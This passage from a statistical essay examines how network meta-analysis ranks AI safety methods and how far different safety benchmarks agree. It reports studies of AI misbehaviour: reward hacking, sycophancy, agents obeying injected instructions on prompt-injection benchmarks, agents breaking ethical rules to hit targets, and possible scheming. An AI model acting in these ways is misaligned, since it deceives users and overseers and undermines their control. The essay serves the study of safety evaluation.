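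Eun and Yoo also ran a broader analysis that added three trials and two treatments, breathing meditation and mindful stretching. The estimates for yoga and resistance exercise stayed at −0.32, but their probabilities of being best fell to 2.8% and 13.3%. Mindful stretching had a 75.7% probability of being best. Its estimated effect was −1.05, with an interval from −2.17 to 0.07.

Mindful stretching also had the highest SUCRA, at 92%. An imprecisely estimated treatment ranks first on both metrics if its estimate is extreme enough, and small trials produce extreme estimates more often than large ones do. The evidence can't rule out that mindful stretching came first by chance, and Eun and Yoo conclude that the trials don't support a reliable hierarchy. They rated their confidence in all ten comparisons of the main network as very low.

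### Simulations with equally good treatments

Real networks can't show whether a ranking is wrong, because nobody knows the true order. Kibret, Richer and Beyene (2014), in *Bias in identification of the best treatment in a Bayesian network meta-analysis*, therefore simulated trials with known success rates, 50% for each of three treatments and 10% for a reference treatment. They varied the number of studies, the size of each study and the shape of the network, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. Because the three treatments were equally good, a fair ranking should on average give each a one-in-three probability of being best.

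When every comparison with the reference had the same number of studies, the three averages were within about two percentage points of 33%. When the comparisons had one, five and fifteen studies, the averages were 43%, 31% and 26%, respectively. Whenever the numbers of studies differed, the treatment with the fewest had the highest average.

A standard result for normal distributions explains these numbers. If three treatments have equal means and independent errors with variances *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃, then

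probability that treatment 1 is best = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ = *v*₁/√((*v*₁ + *v*₂)(*v*₁ + *v*₃)).

If the variances are equal, ρ is 1/2 and the probability is 1/3. If treatment 1 has a much larger variance than the others, ρ approaches 1 and the probability approaches 1/2. With studies of equal size, the variance of a pooled estimate is proportional to one divided by the number of studies:

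| Number of studies | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 43% |
| 5 | 31% | 31% |
| 15 | 27% | 26% |

The formula also shows why Kibret and colleagues found that larger studies didn't help. If every study had four times as many patients, all three variances would fall to a quarter of their size, but ρ would stay the same because it depends only on the ratios between them. A field could therefore double all its testing, and the ranking would still favour the least-tested methods to the same extent.

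The shape of the network can have the same effect even when every comparison has the same number of studies. Kibret and colleagues simulated a chain in which studies compared only neighbouring treatments, with the reference at one end. Of the three equally effective treatments, the middle one had about a 25% probability of being best, and the other two had 37% or 38% each. The result was the same with one study of each pair as with fifteen. The middle treatment was compared directly with both of the others, so its effect was estimated most precisely.

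These are averages over many simulations, and the results for a single network can differ greatly from them. With fifteen studies of each treatment against the reference, the standard deviation of the probability of being best was still about 25 percentage points. So even with many studies, a perfectly balanced network of equally good treatments will often appear to have a leader, and more data can't identify a best treatment when none exists.

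Unequal precision matters much less when one treatment is clearly better. Kibret and colleagues ran another version in which one treatment succeeded in 80% of patients and the other three in 20%. The better treatment's average probability of being best was 83% with one study per comparison. It rounded to 100% with three studies per comparison, and also when the numbers of studies were unequal.

That was an easy test, because the gap is equivalent to an odds ratio of 16. But gaps this large do occur between safety methods. In the experiments on bad medical advice described in the first section, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 63 times as high with inoculation prompting as with persona vectors. Unequal precision is not a concern for that pair, at least on those questions. The distortion matters when methods have similar effects, which is also when people most want a ranking.

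Davies and Galla (2020), in *Degree irregularity and rank probability bias in network meta-analysis*, extended the simulations to every rank, to trials with more than two treatments and to effects that varied slightly between trials. With four equally good treatments, the least-studied one had too high a probability of being best and of being worst, while the most-studied one had too high a probability of being second or third. The estimated effects showed no such bias, so the distortion arises when effects are converted to ranks.

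In these simulations, where all four treatments had the same true effect, the bias in SUCRA was about ten times smaller because the errors at the top and bottom of the ranking nearly cancelled out. When Davies and Galla gave the treatments different true effects, the errors no longer cancelled, and the bias in SUCRA grew as the number of studies per treatment became more unequal.

Their results suggest a remedy. They took a network of 21 studies in which treatments 2 and 3 appeared in twenty studies each and treatments 1 and 4 in one each. Then they tried three ways of adding ten studies, and summed the absolute errors in all sixteen rank probabilities:

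| Ten added studies | Total error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.74 |
| Treatment 2 against treatment 3 | 1.73 |
| Treatment 1 against treatment 3 | 1.47 |
| Treatment 1 against treatment 4 | 0.16 |

Adding ten studies that compared the two neglected treatments with each other almost eliminated the error, while adding ten studies of the popular pair barely reduced it. These results come from simulations of a single network, and the exact figures would differ in others. The simulations also showed a large gain in the precision of the estimated effects, which is useful even without a ranking.

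### How uncertain are published rankings?

Simulations show what can go wrong but not how often it does. In 2016 Ludovic Trinquart and colleagues reanalysed 58 published networks, with 1,308 trials and 404 treatments in total. According to Medical Xpress' *Treatment rankings derived from network meta-analyses have a substantial degree of imprecision* (2016), the 95% uncertainty interval around a treatment's SUCRA had a median width of 65 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. In about a third of the networks, the top-ranked treatment had at least a 50% probability of not being the best.

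The team also found no evidence of a difference between the first- and second-ranked treatments in 90% of the networks, or between the first and third in 71%. The treatments may still have differed, but the trials didn't provide enough evidence to show it. The average network in this sample had about 23 trials for seven treatments, far more evidence than most AI safety methods have.

According to Chiocchia and colleagues, the common metrics mostly put treatments in similar orders in the survey of 232 published networks from the previous section, and reversals as sharp as the one for blood pressure are rare. The metrics agreed less when the precision of the estimates differed a lot, and most disagreements involved the probability of being best.

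Metrics calculated from the same estimates will usually agree, even if the estimates are too uncertain to support any ranking. If a method ranks first on three metrics, the choice of metric didn't matter, but the second and third metrics add no evidence about the method. Disagreement is more informative because it usually means that one method's estimate is unusually imprecise.

### Are the metrics misleading?

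Salanti and colleagues quote several researchers who have concluded that rankings can't be trusted. Kibret and colleagues advise against basing decisions on rank probabilities, especially if no study has compared the treatments directly. Wang and Carter warn that SUCRA results "can be misleading". Mills and colleagues complain that standard errors play "an unduly small role" in the ranks, which seems to be the opposite of Kibret's complaint.

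Both complaints can be right. The simulations show that standard errors do affect the ranks, but not in the way most readers would want. Weak evidence often raises a treatment's probability of being best and can raise or lower its SUCRA, whereas people expect it to count against the treatment. It makes little difference if the estimate is extreme, as with mindful stretching.

Salanti and colleagues defend each metric as a correct answer to its own question. If the question is which treatment is most likely to have the best average effect, an untested one may be the correct answer, because it has a good chance of being either the best or the worst. They also show that SUCRA doesn't consistently favour or penalise treatments with imprecise estimates, so no simple correction would fix it.

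Ades, Pedder and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment recommendations based on Network Meta-Analysis*, reply that this sets the bar too low, because anyone could invent another metric and a question to go with it. They propose a definition of a valid ranking under uncertainty, with two conditions:

- If two treatments are equally uncertain, the one with the higher expected value ranks higher.
- If two treatments have the same expected value, the less uncertain one ranks higher.

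The probability of being best breaks the second condition because it ranked the least precisely estimated of Papakonstantinou's three equal treatments first. SUCRA also breaks it, because it left the three tied. Ades and colleagues go further, saying that both metrics can have the "perverse effect" of favouring more uncertain treatments.

Their definition assumes a decision-maker who dislikes risk. They explain that a risk-neutral decision-maker would pick the treatment with the highest expected value and ignore the uncertainty. Such a person wouldn't need SUCRA or the probability of being best either.

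The probability of being best can be accurate and still mislead most readers, because they will usually take first place in a safety league table as a recommendation. It seems more useful for deciding what to test next. A method with a good chance of being either the best or the worst is an excellent candidate for another experiment, although it is a poor choice for immediate use.

### A new safety method on a small benchmark

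Suppose four established safety methods each have a log odds ratio of −0.80 against the base model, with a standard error of 0.10. If the base model gives unsafe answers to 20% of questions, each method reduces this to about 10%. A team then tests a fifth method once, on a benchmark of 200 questions. The base model gives 40 unsafe answers without the new method and 22, or 11%, with it.

The new method's log odds ratio is −0.70, slightly worse than those of the other four, and its standard error is 0.29. If we treat the errors as independent, the new method has a 25% probability of being best and each established method has 19%. It therefore ranks first by probability of being best, even though its estimate is the worst of the five. It also has a 49% probability of being worst, and it ranks last on SUCRA.

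The table below shows what would happen with a larger benchmark or a better result, if the base model's rate stayed at 20%:

| Unsafe answers with the new method | Questions | Probability of being best | SUCRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 11% | 2,000 | 4% | 24% |
| 8% | 200 | 68% | 78% |
| 8% | 2,000 | 89% | 97% |

A slightly inferior method does worse on both metrics when its developers test it more thoroughly, so they have a reason to stop at 200 questions if they care about their place in the table. Developers of a better method have a reason to test more, because a small benchmark lowers its SUCRA by 19 points. Readers therefore have reason to be suspicious of a developer who could easily have run a larger test and didn't.

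Very small benchmarks cause a further problem, because a method may produce no unsafe answers. Suppose a benchmark has only 20 questions, and the base model gives four unsafe answers while the new method gives none. The standard error formula then fails, and a common fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts. This gives a log odds ratio of −2.41 with a standard error of 1.53. The new method's probability of being best is now about 84%.

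A method with a true unsafe-answer rate of 10%, no better than the established four, would also have about a 12% chance of a perfect score on 20 questions. If eight teams each tested such a method, we should expect about one of them to report that its method had eliminated unsafe answers. The 84% figure doesn't account for this, because the calculation is based on the assumption that a huge improvement is no less plausible in advance than a modest one. A Bayesian analyst could use a prior that makes huge improvements less likely, but would have to justify it.

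All these figures assume that the standard error is right. If it leaves out the effect of repeated questions or the variation between training runs (see the first section), the distribution will be too narrow. A lucky estimate could then put the method first on every metric, including SUCRA, with an interval that is misleadingly short. Even with a correct standard error, these figures don't show how well the method would work on a different benchmark.

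Researchers who can run one more experiment should therefore consider which methods to compare. They usually test the new method against a popular one, which adds evidence about a method that already has plenty. The simulations by Davies and Galla suggest that comparing the new method with another rarely tested one would often do more to correct the ranking.

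## What does a ranking mean when a method's effect varies between benchmarks?

SUCRA and the probability of being best compare the average effects of safety methods. But a developer choosing a method usually wants to know which one will work better in a new setting, such as a different model or a different kind of misbehaviour. If the effects vary a lot between benchmarks, a method that is almost certainly better than another on average can be only slightly more likely to work better in a new setting.

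### Better on average, or better next time?

Suppose a network meta-analysis estimates that method A beats method B by 0.20 on the log odds scale, with a standard error of 0.07. The probability that A is better on average is Φ(0.20/0.07), or 99.8%. In a ranking of just these two methods, A's SUCRA would also be 99.8%.

Now suppose the true difference between A and B varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation τ of 0.6. The difference on a new benchmark may not be 0.20, because the estimated average is uncertain and because the true difference there may not equal the average. Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of √(0.07² + 0.6²) = 0.604. The probability that A is better on the new benchmark is Φ(0.20/0.604), or about 63%.

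| τ | A better on average | A better on a new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 99.8% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 99.8% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | 58% |

The middle column stays the same because the standard error is fixed at 0.07 in every row. More heterogeneity would normally increase the standard error too, but enough studies can bring it back down. More studies don't reduce τ. With unlimited data and a τ of 0.6, the first probability would rise to 100%, while the second would only go from 63.0% to 63.1%.

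A probability of 63% doesn't show how large the difference between A and B would be. About 95% of new benchmarks would have a difference in log odds between −0.98 and 1.38, so the odds of an unsafe answer with B could be from 0.37 to 4.0 times the odds with A. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the expected proportion of comparable studies with a relevant benefit or harm. Suppose the developer considers a difference relevant if it changes the odds by a factor of at least 1.5. A would be better by at least that much on 37% of new benchmarks, and B on 16%. On the other 47%, the difference would be too small to matter to the developer.

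The same thing happens in medicine. In *Evaluating the Quality of Evidence from a Network Meta-Analysis*, Salanti, Del Giovane and colleagues (2014) examined treatments for chronically discharging ears. Quinolone antibiotics ranked first, other antibiotics second, antiseptics third and no treatment last. But for five of the six pairs, all except quinolones and no treatment, the range of effects expected in a new study included results favouring either option. Salanti and colleagues suggest that heterogeneity may matter less for confidence in a ranking than for confidence in the effects, because ranks depend mainly on mean effects. That is reasonable if readers want a ranking of averages, but most readers probably want to know what to use next.

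### A P-score for the next study

Rosenberger, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive P-score for treatment ranking in Bayesian network meta-analysis*, adapted the P-score to this question. They start from draws of the kind described earlier, except that each draw now contains a value of τ as well as the average effects. If *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ are the average effects of two methods in one draw, scaled so that higher is better, the probability that method *i* beats method *j* in a new study is

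*P*ᵢⱼ(new) = Φ((*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ)/τ).

For each method, they average this over all competitors and then over all draws. The formula has no standard error because the average effects are known within a single draw. The differences between draws reflect the imprecision.

The denominator is τ, even though both methods' effects vary, because the usual model assumes that two methods' effects against the same comparator have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their difference is then τ² + τ² − 2 × 0.5 × τ² = τ².

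If τ is close to zero, each pairwise probability is close to 0 or 1 within a draw, and the result is the ordinary Bayesian P-score. As τ grows, every probability moves towards 0.5, and so does every method's score. Rosenberger and colleagues calculated both versions for 24 studies of ways to help people stop smoking:

| Treatment | P-score | Predictive P-score |
|---|---|---|
| Group counselling | 0.88 | 0.75 |
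| Individual counselling | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Self-help | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| No contact | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The order stays the same, but group counselling's lead over individual counselling shrinks from 0.19 to 0.12. The other example, on the side effects of cancer drugs, has less heterogeneity, and the scores change less. The top score falls from 0.92 to 0.87.

The predictive version can also change the order. If τ is much larger than all the standard errors, every pair of methods has nearly the same total uncertainty, so the methods rank in order of their estimated effects. In that case, unequal precision, which could push the method with the best estimate into third place on SUCRA, hardly affects the ranking. But all the scores are then close to 0.5, so the order is little help in predicting which method will do better on a new benchmark.

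A predictive P-score also assumes that the effects in a new study come from the same distribution as those in the old ones. A developer can't rely on this assumption when planning to use a method on a much larger model, or against an attack that no benchmark covers. The score then understates the uncertainty by an unknown amount.

### Estimating τ from a few studies

All these predictions depend on τ, which is much harder to estimate than an average. The number of studies matters most here, and adding questions to existing benchmarks soon stops helping. Suppose we could measure the true effect in every study perfectly, and that these effects followed a normal distribution. A 95% confidence interval for τ would still be very wide:

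| Studies | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 × estimate | 32 × estimate |
| 4 | 0.57 × estimate | 3.7 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.69 × estimate | 1.8 × estimate |
| 24 | 0.78 × estimate | 1.4 × estimate |

Real studies also have sampling errors, which add to the uncertainty. Turner, Domínguez‐Islas and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating external evidence on between‐trial heterogeneity in network meta‐analysis*, cite a review in which the median medical network had 21 studies, but only two per comparison. They analysed the same smoking data and estimated τ at 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.27. Group counselling had an average log odds ratio of 1.09 against no contact. If we take that average as exact, the probability that group counselling does better in a new study is 91% when τ is 0.82, 98% when it is 0.55 and 80% when it is 1.27.

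The choice of formula for estimating the between-study variance, τ², can also matter. *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* (2015) reviews 16 estimators and reports that they can give noticeably different or even conflicting results. Some never return zero and tend to overestimate τ² when its true value is small or there are few studies. The widely used DerSimonian–Laird estimator tends to underestimate τ².

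Small benchmarks can also make a method's effect seem to vary when it is consistent, or seem consistent when it varies. In *Estimation of heterogeneity variance based on a generalized Q statistic in meta‐analysis* (2023), every estimator of the between-study variance τ² tested on log odds ratios from small samples had considerable bias, upwards when τ² was zero and downwards when it was larger.

A common way to allow for this uncertainty is a prediction interval, a range intended to contain the true effect in a new study. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula,

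average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average and *t* comes from a *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom fewer than the number of studies. With many studies, *t* is close to 1.96, but with four it is 4.30.

In the first section, we treated the estimated τ of 0.14 for inoculation prompting as exact, which put about 95% of true odds ratios between 0.40 and 0.70. The formula above gives a wider range, from 0.26 to about 1.07. Inoculation prompting helped on all four sets of bad training examples, but four sets are too few to rule out that it would have no effect on a fifth.

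Even this interval can be too narrow. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, explain that conventional intervals can contain the new effect less often than they should because they don't fully account for the uncertainty about τ. Their simulation-based method had coverage at least as good as that of existing methods, usually with only modestly wider intervals. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, take a related approach. Their 95% intervals typically reached the correct coverage in simulations with more than three studies, but many safety methods don't have three comparable studies.

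### What a larger τ does to the average

SUCRA ranks average effects, but τ still affects it. A random-effects analysis weights each study by 1/(SE² + τ²), so a larger τ makes the weights more equal and the interval around the average wider. We can see this by giving the four inoculation-prompting comparisons different values of τ. The comparison on insecure code is the least precise.

| τ | Weight of the code comparison | Average odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
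|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.55 | 0.50–0.59 |
| 0.14 (estimated) | 14% | 0.53 | 0.45–0.63 |
| 0.6 | 24% | 0.52 | 0.29–0.95 |

With a τ of 0.6, the four comparisons get almost equal weight, although one is far less precise than the others. This makes sense if each comparison samples one effect from a wide range, because measuring one effect very precisely reveals little about the rest. However, it also means that a small, badly made benchmark can shift the average almost as much as a large, careful one. The reweighting barely changes the average in this example, but it could change which method ranks first in a network where the small benchmarks favour one method.

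### One τ for every comparison

Most network meta-analyses assume that τ is the same for every pair of treatments. In *Extending DerSimonian and Laird's methodology to perform network meta‐analyses*, Jackson, Law and colleagues (2015) adopt this assumption partly because most datasets have too few studies to support a more complicated model. The assumption also lets reviewers assign some heterogeneity to a pair that only one study has compared.

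The drawback of using one heterogeneity estimate for the whole network is that heterogeneity in some comparisons affects the estimate used for all the others. In the ear example, the separate estimates of τ² ranged from 0.31 to 1.22, and the network analysis replaced them all with 0.73. Salanti and colleagues point out that even a comparison whose studies agree with one another can be given a substantial τ.

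Hu, Wang and O’Connor (2021), in *A likelihood ratio test for the homogeneity of between-study variance*, tested the assumption that τ is the same for every comparison, using 98 studies of antibiotics that prevent respiratory disease in cattle. They had a biological reason to doubt it, because almost no animals fall ill in some untreated herds, while at least half do in others. The benefit of an antibiotic over no treatment should therefore vary a lot, while the difference between two good antibiotics should be more consistent. As expected, the estimated τ was higher for comparisons with untreated cattle (0.75) than for comparisons between antibiotics (0.36). Assuming a single τ for all comparisons gave an estimate of 0.56. The evidence that the two values of τ really differ was borderline, with a p-value of 0.052 from their preferred simulation-based test.

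If the separate values are right, the common one misleads in both directions. Suppose one antibiotic beats another by 0.20 on average and beats no treatment by 1.0, and ignore the uncertainty in these averages:

| Comparison | New-study probability with common τ | With separate τ |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the other antibiotic | 64% | 71% |
| Better than no treatment | 96% | 91% |

Safety benchmarks could easily show the same pattern, because base models also differ greatly in how often they misbehave. A common τ would then overstate how much the difference between two methods varies across benchmarks, and understate how much each method's effect compared with no safeguard varies.

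Estimating a separate τ for every pair is unreliable when few studies compare each pair. In a network of eight prostate cancer treatments, Turner and colleagues estimated a common τ of 0.09. When they let τ differ between pairs and used vague priors, the same data gave estimates between 0.51 and 0.93 for comparisons with observation alone. Most pairs had two trials or fewer, so the priors largely determined the estimates. With priors based on earlier meta-analyses, the estimates were about 0.11. Medical reviewers can take such priors from the large Cochrane database. AI safety researchers would first have to build a similar record of how much effects vary between benchmarks.

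### Does the ranking apply to new questions or new subjects?

Estimating variation between studies requires deciding what counts as a study. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how much results depend on this decision, though they compared AI models rather than safety methods and tested knowledge rather than safety. They gave 15 models 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using 100 different wordings of the prompt. They then used tests of every pair of models to calculate a rank confidence interval for each model, a range of ranks that should contain its true rank.

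They repeated the analysis with three different units:

| Unit | Number of units | Ranks | What the ranking covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to one question with one prompt | 570,000 | Clearly separated | This exact set of questions and prompts |
| One prompt, averaged over all subjects | 100 | Clearly separated | New prompts for the same questions |
| One subject, averaged over questions and prompts | 57 | Overlapping | New subjects of a similar kind |

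The models' average scores are identical in all three analyses. Only the uncertainty changes, because each analysis measures how much the difference between two models varies across its own units. With subjects as units, any of three models could rank fourth. Having fewer units doesn't fully explain this, because the ranks remained clear when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 of the prompts. The models' relative performance must therefore vary more between subjects than between prompts.

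The standard error can depend heavily on whether we treat subjects or individual answers as independent. Suppose one model scores two percentage points higher than another on average, and its lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 57 subjects, the standard error is 10/√57, or 1.3 points, so the lead is 1.5 standard errors. If we instead treat 570,000 answers as independent, and the difference on a single answer has a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error is 0.07 points and the same lead is 30 standard errors.

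When subjects are the units, the ranking refers to the average over a large population of subjects, not to the result on one new subject. With enough subjects the ranks would separate again, but in the invented example the leading model would still have only a 58% chance of being better on the next subject.

Some of the clear ranks also reflected differences too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated models within two percentage points of each other as equivalent, the rank intervals overlapped for all three units. In 27 of the 57 subjects, including virology, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. Dropping subjects that barely separate the models makes a ranking easier to read, but the ranking then applies only to subjects on which models differ.

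For safety methods, the possible units include questions, benchmarks, training runs and base models. The 2,400 answers assumed for each percentage in the first section would support a claim about similar questions put to the same trained model. The four sets of bad examples support a weaker claim about new sets of bad examples. Neither supports a claim about a new base model, which would require tests on a sample of base models. A league table that reports thousands of answers and a very small error should therefore state which unit was used to calculate that error.

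### The same method can help and harm

Heterogeneity is easiest to ignore if a method always helps and only the size of the benefit varies. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found methods whose effects changed direction. Consistency training teaches a model to respond in similar ways to related prompts or across repeated attempts, usually without human-written answers. They first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied one of seven versions of consistency training and measured the change:

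- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
- Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training data, as described in the first section.
- Reliance on spurious correlations means using misleading shortcuts learned from the training data.
- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

The table shows the average change in the misalignment rate, in percentage points, for four of the seven methods. Negative numbers are improvements. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs, which the paper gives only for some methods. The last column is a simple average of the other four.

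| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlations | Sycophancy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-augmented consistency training | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 | −17.3 |
| Activation consistency training | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 | −11.0 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 ± 28.6 | +0.2 ± 1.6 | −3.9 ± 12.1 | −1.7 ± 15.4 | −8.3 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 ± 13.0 | −5.3 ± 5.9 | +0.1 ± 11.7 | +7.8 ± 16.8 | −2.3 |

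The first two methods train the model to ignore misleading cues in a prompt, one through its outputs and the other through its internal activations. Diverse decoding generates several answers and trains the model on the one a separate model ranks highest. Self-refinement trains the model on its own revised drafts.

Activation consistency training ranks second of the seven methods on the simple average. It is best against reward hacking but worst against both spurious correlations and sycophancy. A developer who picked it for its average rank, hoping to reduce sycophancy, would have made the problem worse.

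The paper reports 602 runs, but its tests for the four kinds of misalignment add up to 682, apparently because the first two methods had 80 runs each and the text includes only 80 for both together. Across all methods, misalignment fell in 72% of the runs on emergent misalignment and 63% of those on reward hacking, but in only 25% of those on sycophancy. It fell in 50% of the runs on spurious correlations, as expected if the direction of change were random.

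The spread between runs is also large, and much of it seems to come from differences between the base models. Diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 61, 45 and 37 points in three of the five smaller models. The average over all five was 27.7 points, so the other two must have had almost no improvement between them. Africa and Mani trained each smaller model with five random seeds, but more seeds wouldn't show how well the method would work on a sixth model.

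Effects also varied with model size and earlier training. On two 70-billion-parameter models, all ten runs on reward hacking made it worse, by 23 points on average, although most runs on the smaller models had reduced it. The ten runs covered five methods with one seed each, so Africa and Mani call the result exploratory. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but changed it by an average of −0.2 points in the version its developers had already trained to follow instructions.

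Some of the apparent improvement in the table's best scores may come from damage to the models. After the first two methods, the models scored only 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% after the other methods. The increase in sycophancy also depends on the starting point, because these models were already sycophantic and consistency training reinforced that. Earlier researchers had applied the first two methods to ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts were mostly not sycophantic, so the training reinforced good behaviour.

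Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses misbehaviour that takes many different forms, such as reward hacking, and strengthens misbehaviour that follows a stable pattern, such as sycophancy. If they are right, some of the variation between benchmarks is predictable, and a separate ranking for each kind of misalignment would be more useful than one overall ranking with a large τ.

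Four kinds of misalignment are too few to predict statistically how a method will affect a fifth. For activation consistency training, the prediction interval formula gives a range from −171 to +149 points, which is wider than the scale. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model deliberately conceals its aims, but they expect it to be a stable pattern like sycophancy. Their theory therefore implies that consistency training could make scheming worse, even if the method reduces misalignment on average.

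## Do safety benchmarks put AI models in the same order?

In the previous section, activation consistency training was the best of seven methods against reward hacking and the worst against sycophancy. If safety benchmarks often give such different rankings, it's unclear what a ranking pooled over several of them would mean. The simplest check is to run the same AI models on several benchmarks and compare the resulting orders, which several teams did in 2026.

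These teams compared models, and none set out to measure what a safety method does to a base model. But researchers test safety methods on many of the same benchmarks, so the results are still relevant to whether those benchmarks can be pooled.

### Measuring agreement

Kendall's tau compares two orders by taking the share of pairs that both rank the same way and subtracting the share that they rank in opposite ways. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Six models make 15 pairs, so if two benchmarks disagree about only one pair, tau is 14/15 − 1/15, or 0.87. This tau is unrelated to the τ that stands for heterogeneity.

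Spearman's rank correlation also runs from −1 to 1. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated on the models' ranks instead of their scores.

Kendall's W measures agreement among any number of orders. For each model, add up its ranks on all the benchmarks. If the benchmarks agree, the best model's total will be far below the worst model's. If they disagree, the totals will be similar. With *m* benchmarks and *n* models,

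W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. W is 1 if every benchmark gives the same order and 0 if all the totals are equal. When models tie, they share the average of their ranks, and a correction reduces the denominator.

If unrelated benchmarks order the models at random, W averages 1/*m* for *m* benchmarks, or 0.25 for four, rather than 0. If there are no ties, the average Spearman correlation between two benchmarks is (*m*W − 1)/(*m* − 1). With four benchmarks, a W of 0.25 therefore means an average correlation of 0, and a W of 0.10 means one of −0.20.

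### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested twelve models as agents, which means that the models could use tools such as email or a command line. They used four benchmarks:

- AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that the user asks for (50 tasks).
- AgentDojo measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails or web pages that the agent reads (250 cases in five simulated workspaces).
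- InjecAgent also measures prompt injection (50 cases). The team used its stronger attacks because the standard ones almost never worked on most of the models.
- ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks legal or ethical rules to reach a performance target (78 to 80 runs).

Llama 4 Maverick did not finish AgentHarm because of rate limits, so eleven models have complete results. The scores below are rates of unsafe behaviour, so lower is better. The last two columns show the sum of each model's four ranks, first with the scores as published and then with the AgentDojo order reversed.

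| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | Rank total | Total, AgentDojo reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 17 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 18.5 | 22.5 |
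| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 23 | 30 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 25 | 25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 23.5 | 20.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 27 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 27 | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 34 | 44 |

Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, and conclude that the four rankings are essentially unrelated. The rounded scores in the table give a higher value. The published totals have an *S* of 267, so W, corrected for ties, is 12 × 267 / 16,848, or 0.19. Rounding or a different treatment of ties might explain the difference. Both values are below the 0.25 that random orders would give on average.

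Some of the disagreement between the benchmarks is just imprecision, because two of the four can hardly rank these models. On InjecAgent, ten of the eleven models tie at zero. On AgentHarm, eight of the eleven score between 0.04 and 0.12 (two to six tasks out of 50), and their confidence intervals overlap.

A p-value of 0.94 means that random orders would agree at least this well 94% of the time. The benchmarks therefore disagreed slightly more than chance would suggest, which can happen when one benchmark tends to reverse the order given by the others, as AgentDojo does here. AgentDojo's strongest association, with ODCV-Bench, is negative (tau = −0.53). Grok 4.20 ranks as the safest model on AgentDojo but the least safe on the other three benchmarks.

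GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently obeyed almost all the hidden instructions on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo scores to highly capable agents following every instruction, including the injected ones. They also note that the models' rankings are very similar in four of the five workspaces, with taus between 0.76 and 0.92. However, those taus would be the same if the scores in every workspace were reversed, so they don't show which way the scale runs.

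The direction depends on what AgentDojo's "security" score means, because Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus security. This is correct if security is the share of attacks the agent resisted. However, Invariant Labs' introduction to AgentDojo describes security as "whether an attacker can achieve their goal". If the software recorded it that way, one minus security would be the share of attacks that failed. But that one-line description doesn't show how the software stores its results, and some evidence supports the published direction. Llama 4 Maverick obeyed 42% of the injections on InjecAgent and 92% on AgentDojo, and reversing the scale would turn the 92% into a puzzling 8%.

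None of this proves an error, but the conclusion depends heavily on the AgentDojo column. If that column is reversed, *S* rises to 784 and W to 0.56, a level of agreement that random orders would reach only about 1% of the time. Much of that agreement would come from Grok, which would then be last on every benchmark. Without Grok, the other ten models all tie on InjecAgent, which leaves three benchmarks with a W of 0.48. Random orders on three benchmarks would average 0.33 and reach 0.48 about 17% of the time. The published W is therefore weak evidence that safety benchmarks are unrelated, and reversing AgentDojo would give only modest evidence that they agree.

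### A trade-off that disappeared

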